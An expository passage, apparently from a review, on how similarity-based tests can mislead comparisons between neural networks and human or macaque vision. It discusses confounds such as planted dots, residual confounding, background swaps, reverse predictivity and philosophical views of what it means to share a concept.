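In both simulations, the researchers had fitted the dot positions to the matrix they wanted to imitate, and a natural confound is unlikely to fit it so closely. For the last simulation, they used only the hierarchy of categories. They took 910 images of human and animal faces and bodies and of natural and artificial objects, and placed the dots by hand. Dots for living things were closer to one another than to those for objects, and dots for faces were closer to one another than to those for bodies. Averaged over five such arrangements, the dot-finding networks matched recordings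 from human inferotemporal cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. Random positions gave a significantly worse match.

This last result matters most for ordinary photographs. Dogs look more like cats than like ships in shape, colour and texture. Many visible properties therefore follow the same hierarchy as the categories, and a network that relied on any one of them could produce a matrix much like people's. *Dogs aren't Cars* describes a related problem with centred kernel alignment. When a set of images covers many categories, the score mostly reflects whether two networks separate the categories, and is a poor measure of whether they agree on individual images.

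Dujmović and colleagues conclude that inferring a shared mechanism from a high score is probably a mistake, but their simulations show only that it can be. They planted the confounds themselves, and they acknowledge that their results don't show whether such confounds explain any published score. Removing the dot also ruined both the networks' accuracy and their match with the other system, so a test that changed the images' appearance would easily have revealed their reliance on it.

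Dujmović and colleagues recommend changing images to test a particular hypothesis. In one of their examples, a system that registers only gloss and a system that registers only shape both place a balloon near a light bulb and far from a dog. More photographs of balloons, bulbs and dogs wouldn't distinguish the two systems, but a glossy china dog would, because the first system would place it near the bulb and the second near the living dog. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* repeats the recommendation and argues that without such changes RSA can't show whether networks and people are alike. Dujmović and colleagues also recommend more varied image sets, but they say the most important step is perhaps for researchers to state which conclusions RSA supports. A high score supports the claim that two similarity matrices match, not the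 vaguer claim that two systems are "similar".

### What a control leaves behind

Residual confounding is the influence a confound still has after an experimenter has tried to remove it. It can arise because the measure of the confound is noisy or incomplete.

The effect of noise, which Westfall and Yarkoni showed with ice-cream sales and rough heat ratings, is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a model's choices depend on low-level similarity and not at all on high-level similarity. Low-level similarity has a correlation of r with high-level similarity and q with the choices. The experimenter's measure of low-level similarity has a reliability of ρ, the share of its variation that reflects the real thing. After controlling for the measure, the correlation between high-level similarity and the choices is

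r q (1 − ρ) / √[(1 − r²ρ)(1 − q²ρ)]

With a perfect measure, ρ is 1 and the result is zero, as it should be. If r and q are both 0.6 and ρ is 0.7, the result is 0.14, compared with 0.36 without any control. In a test with 300 triplets, a correlation of 0.14 would be statistically significant more often than not. The experimenter would then report that the model judges by high-level similarity, even though it never does in this example.

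Selecting triplets with the same noisy measure helps a great deal, but it doesn't fully solve the problem either. With the numbers above, an increase of one standard deviation in high-level similarity would still come with an increase of about 0.24 standard deviations in true low-level similarity, compared with 0.6 before selection.

A property that nobody measures can bias the result even more. Suppose an experimenter balances 100 triplets for colour, so that colour favours the same-category image in 50 of them. Nobody measures texture, which favours that image in 70. A model that judges only by texture will choose the same-category image 70% of the time, and the experimenter cannot find the cause by adjusting for colour.

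Controls for low-level statistics are most likely to miss mid-level features such as paws, wheels and handles. These features are too complex for pixel sums or a network's early layers to measure well, but a network can detect them without grouping things as people do. They also predict category better than colour does, since most vehicles have wheels but vehicles come in every colour. Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that can completely remove confounds from natural images when the experimenter doesn't know what the confounds are.

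One reply is that no single test has to exclude every other explanation. A network might group animals by their fur, both in photographs balanced for an early layer and in a grid balanced for shape. But fur can't explain success on pairs of images built from the same patches, because the fur is the same in both. Each test with a different measure or kind of image removes some of the remaining explanations. Experimenters can speed this up by looking for images for which the remaining explanations predict different results. The Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* describes a review of this approach by Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte, who call such images controversial stimuli.

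The reply is good, but it requires the same model to pass all the tests. So far the evidence comes from different models, with VGG-16 in one experiment, ResNet50 in another and DINOv2 in a third. A single model could also pass each test in a different way, for example by relying on fur in photographs and on the curve of an ear in silhouettes. That explanation becomes less believable with every test the model passes, because each test requires a new visual clue that produces the same groupings people make.

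### Which features predict the brain?

Experimenters sometimes use neural predictivity to decide which layer of a network is "low-level" or "high-level", but it has the same weakness as agreement about similarity. *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2024) tested what accounts for scores on one of Brain-Score's measures. It used the recordings from macaque inferotemporal cortex described above, made while the monkeys looked at objects pasted onto random backgrounds.

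They first fitted the usual weights for predicting the monkeys' responses from a network's responses. Then they took 168 pairs of images that showed the same object, in the same position, on different backgrounds. In the control condition, the network received the image that the monkey had seen. In the other condition, it received the other image in the pair. If the predictions depended on the object, the swap should have made little difference. The share of variation explained fell by more than half for all four networks tested.

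Malhotra and Bowers seem right to conclude that the score is a poor measure of how well networks model object recognition. But that doesn't mean the networks and the monkeys differ, because the monkeys' cells may respond to backgrounds too. If so, a good model of those cells should predict worse when it receives the wrong background. Malhotra and Bowers also point out that the remaining score could come from texture rather than objects, since the swap left the object's surface unchanged.

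The same test would work with triplets. An experimenter could collect people's choices on the original images, then swap the backgrounds only in the images given to the model. If the model's agreement with people then fell sharply, that agreement had depended on backgrounds. People might have used the backgrounds too, which the experimenter could check by showing them the swapped images as well.

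### Predicting in both directions

A network can also predict brain activity well when much of the network has no counterpart in the brain, because the fitted weights can rely on a small part of a layer. If only 20 of a layer's 100 units respond much as a monkey's cells do, the prediction can still be excellent, and the score won't show that most of the layer went unused.

In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) reversed the test by using recordings from macaque inferotemporal cortex to predict each unit in a network. Models that explained about 50% of the variation in the monkeys' responses often contained units that the monkeys' responses couldn't predict. The researchers call these units "unique" and the predictable ones "common".

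Electrodes record from only a small sample of cells, so a network unit might seem to have no match in the brain only because nobody recorded the right cell. Muzellec and Kar checked this by predicting each monkey's cells from another's. The predictions were similarly accurate in both directions, which makes sampling a less likely explanation for the mismatch between the monkeys' cells and the networks.

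The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and faces, against natural backgrounds. They added 300 outlines, drawings and other altered versions of the same objects. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) combines the two directions into one score:

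2 × forward × reverse / (forward + reverse)

If a model explains 50% of the variation in the brain, but the brain explains only 10% of the variation in the model, the model scores about 17%. A plain average would give it 30%, so the formula penalises a model for a large difference between the two directions.

In the triplet task, the cosine of two raw embeddings depends on the model's unique units as well as its common ones. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, found that the units best matched to the brain were better than the worst-matched units at predicting how well people and macaques told objects apart. Computing a model's similarities from its common units alone might therefore bring its odd-one-out choices closer to people's.

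A unit unique to the network doesn't necessarily encode a low-level feature. ImageNet has separate classes for many dog breeds, so a network trained on it needs units that tell them apart. Dog breeders use these distinctions, although macaques have no need for them. Reverse predictivity shows that a unit has no match in the macaque recordings, but not whether it represents a texture or a concept.

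### The best-fitting model may be the wrong one

Reweighting an embedding to fit people's choices creates a similar difficulty. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, asked whether the network that best predicts the choices is also the one most like the system that made them. Nobody can check this with people, so the researchers had networks make the choices instead and knew which network had made them.

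Researchers reweighted 20 networks to fit 4.5 million human choices from THINGS and made each network's choices as variable as people's. They then used one network to generate artificial choices, fitted new weights for all 20 networks to those choices, and compared how well each network predicted them. They repeated this with every network as the generator. Even with millions of triplets, the network that had generated the choices predicted them best less than 80% of the time. The errors were systematic, with some networks regularly predicting best on choices that others had generated.

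Guessing would have found the right network 5% of the time, so the scores do contain information. But the simulation was easier than a real experiment because the true source of the choices was always among the candidates. In a real experiment, the choices come from people, and the candidates are all networks. A high score after reweighting is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the same properties as people, even if it is the highest score in the comparison. Avitan and Golan attribute most of the errors to reweighting, which makes different networks more alike. They used random triplets, and choosing triplets on which the reweighted networks disagree might identify the source more reliably.

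### Disagreement can mislead too

Low agreement doesn't prove that concepts differ, either. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show why with their four artificial neurons, which respond to directions on a circle. Each neuron responds most strongly to its preferred direction and not at all to directions 90 degrees or more away. The preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, but the whole set can be rotated by any angle. One version might have them at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and another at 45, 135, 225 and 315.

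Turning the set loses no information, because a program that reads the neurons only has to turn its own weights by the same angle. Yet the two versions can give different answers in a triplet task. For the directions 60, 120 and 170 degrees, the similarities are:

| Pair of directions | Neurons at 0, 90, 180, 270 | Neurons at 45, 135, 225, 315 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 120 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 120 and 170 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
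| 60 and 170 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The first version rejects 170 degrees and the second rejects 60. An experimenter who saw only these choices might conclude that the two versions represent direction differently, even though both can do the same things with direction.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove a general form of this result. If a transformation of the inputs, such as a rotation, leaves their distribution unchanged, a network can undergo the matching transformation without performing any worse on tasks that treat the inputs alike. Its similarity matrix will change unless this change to the network only rotates or reflects the embeddings, and in many networks it does more than that. They also found the effect in networks trained on images.

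The result doesn't extend to tasks that treat some directions as special, because the two versions are no longer equally good at them. Upright and upside-down faces, for instance, aren't interchangeable for most purposes. It is also unclear how much of the disagreement between people and vision models such symmetries could explain, because most differences between photographs of dogs and trucks don't come from them. If the question is whether a model groups images as people do, a model that groups them differently has failed, whatever information it contains. The result matters when someone goes on to conclude that the model lacks the concept.

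### What counts as sharing a concept

How much a passed test shows also depends on what a concept is. Dujmović and colleagues describe two positions from the philosophy of mind. On the holistic view, a representation gets its content from its relations to other representations in the same system. A concept of dogs is whatever lies very close to the concept of wolves, further from the concept of sheep, and far from the concept of trucks. Holists summarize this as "representation is the representation of similarities". On the externalist view, content depends on a relation to things in the world, so a concept of dogs has to respond to dogs.

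The dot-finding networks are a problem for the simplest holistic view. On marked images, one of them had nearly the same similarities as an ordinary network. A holist would have to accept that the two networks shared their representations, and that they stopped sharing them once the researchers removed a single pixel from each picture. Dujmović and colleagues point out that holists also have to deal with the modulation effect, because they need to say which images the similarities should match on.

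A better version of the view is that a concept is a pattern of similarity and generalisation that stays stable across new examples and changed appearances. The dot-finding network then has no concept of dogs, because its pattern disappears when the dot is removed. On this view, a model that kept agreeing with people across enough conflict triplets, silhouettes and swapped backgrounds would share their concepts, and there would be nothing more to find out.

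An externalist would disagree. A machine that sorts coins by diameter and a cashier who sorts them by value could produce the same piles for years. If someone then drops in a metal washer the size of a coin, the machine will accept it. The externalist will say that the washer revealed that the machine had been tracking size all along. A defender of the stable-pattern view can answer that washers were always possible inputs, so the two patterns were never the same. On either view, it makes sense to test inputs that the two rules would sort differently, which is the purpose of conflict triplets and controversial stimuli.

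The two views disagree more clearly about language models that judge similarity from names alone. Dujmović and colleagues mention Piantadosi and Hill's argument that such models capture important aspects of meaning if meaning comes from relations between internal states. The model's "lime" is connected with limes indirectly, through people who saw limes and wrote about them, so an externalist would be wrong to object that it has no connection at all. Most people's concept of a quark is connected with quarks no more directly. Externalists therefore need to say how direct the connection must be, a question that can't be settled with the triplet task.

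For many purposes, it doesn't matter why a model's similarity judgments match people's. A program that sorts holiday photographs only has to agree with people reliably on holiday photographs. But predicting what a model will do with unusual images requires knowing which properties cause its choices.

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that different systems arrive at similar representations because of how the world is structured, not because the systems are built alike. *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this hypothesis should meet a higher standard of proof than the claim that a particular network resembles the brain. The mimic effect is a reason to agree, because two systems can match on one set of photographs and not on another.
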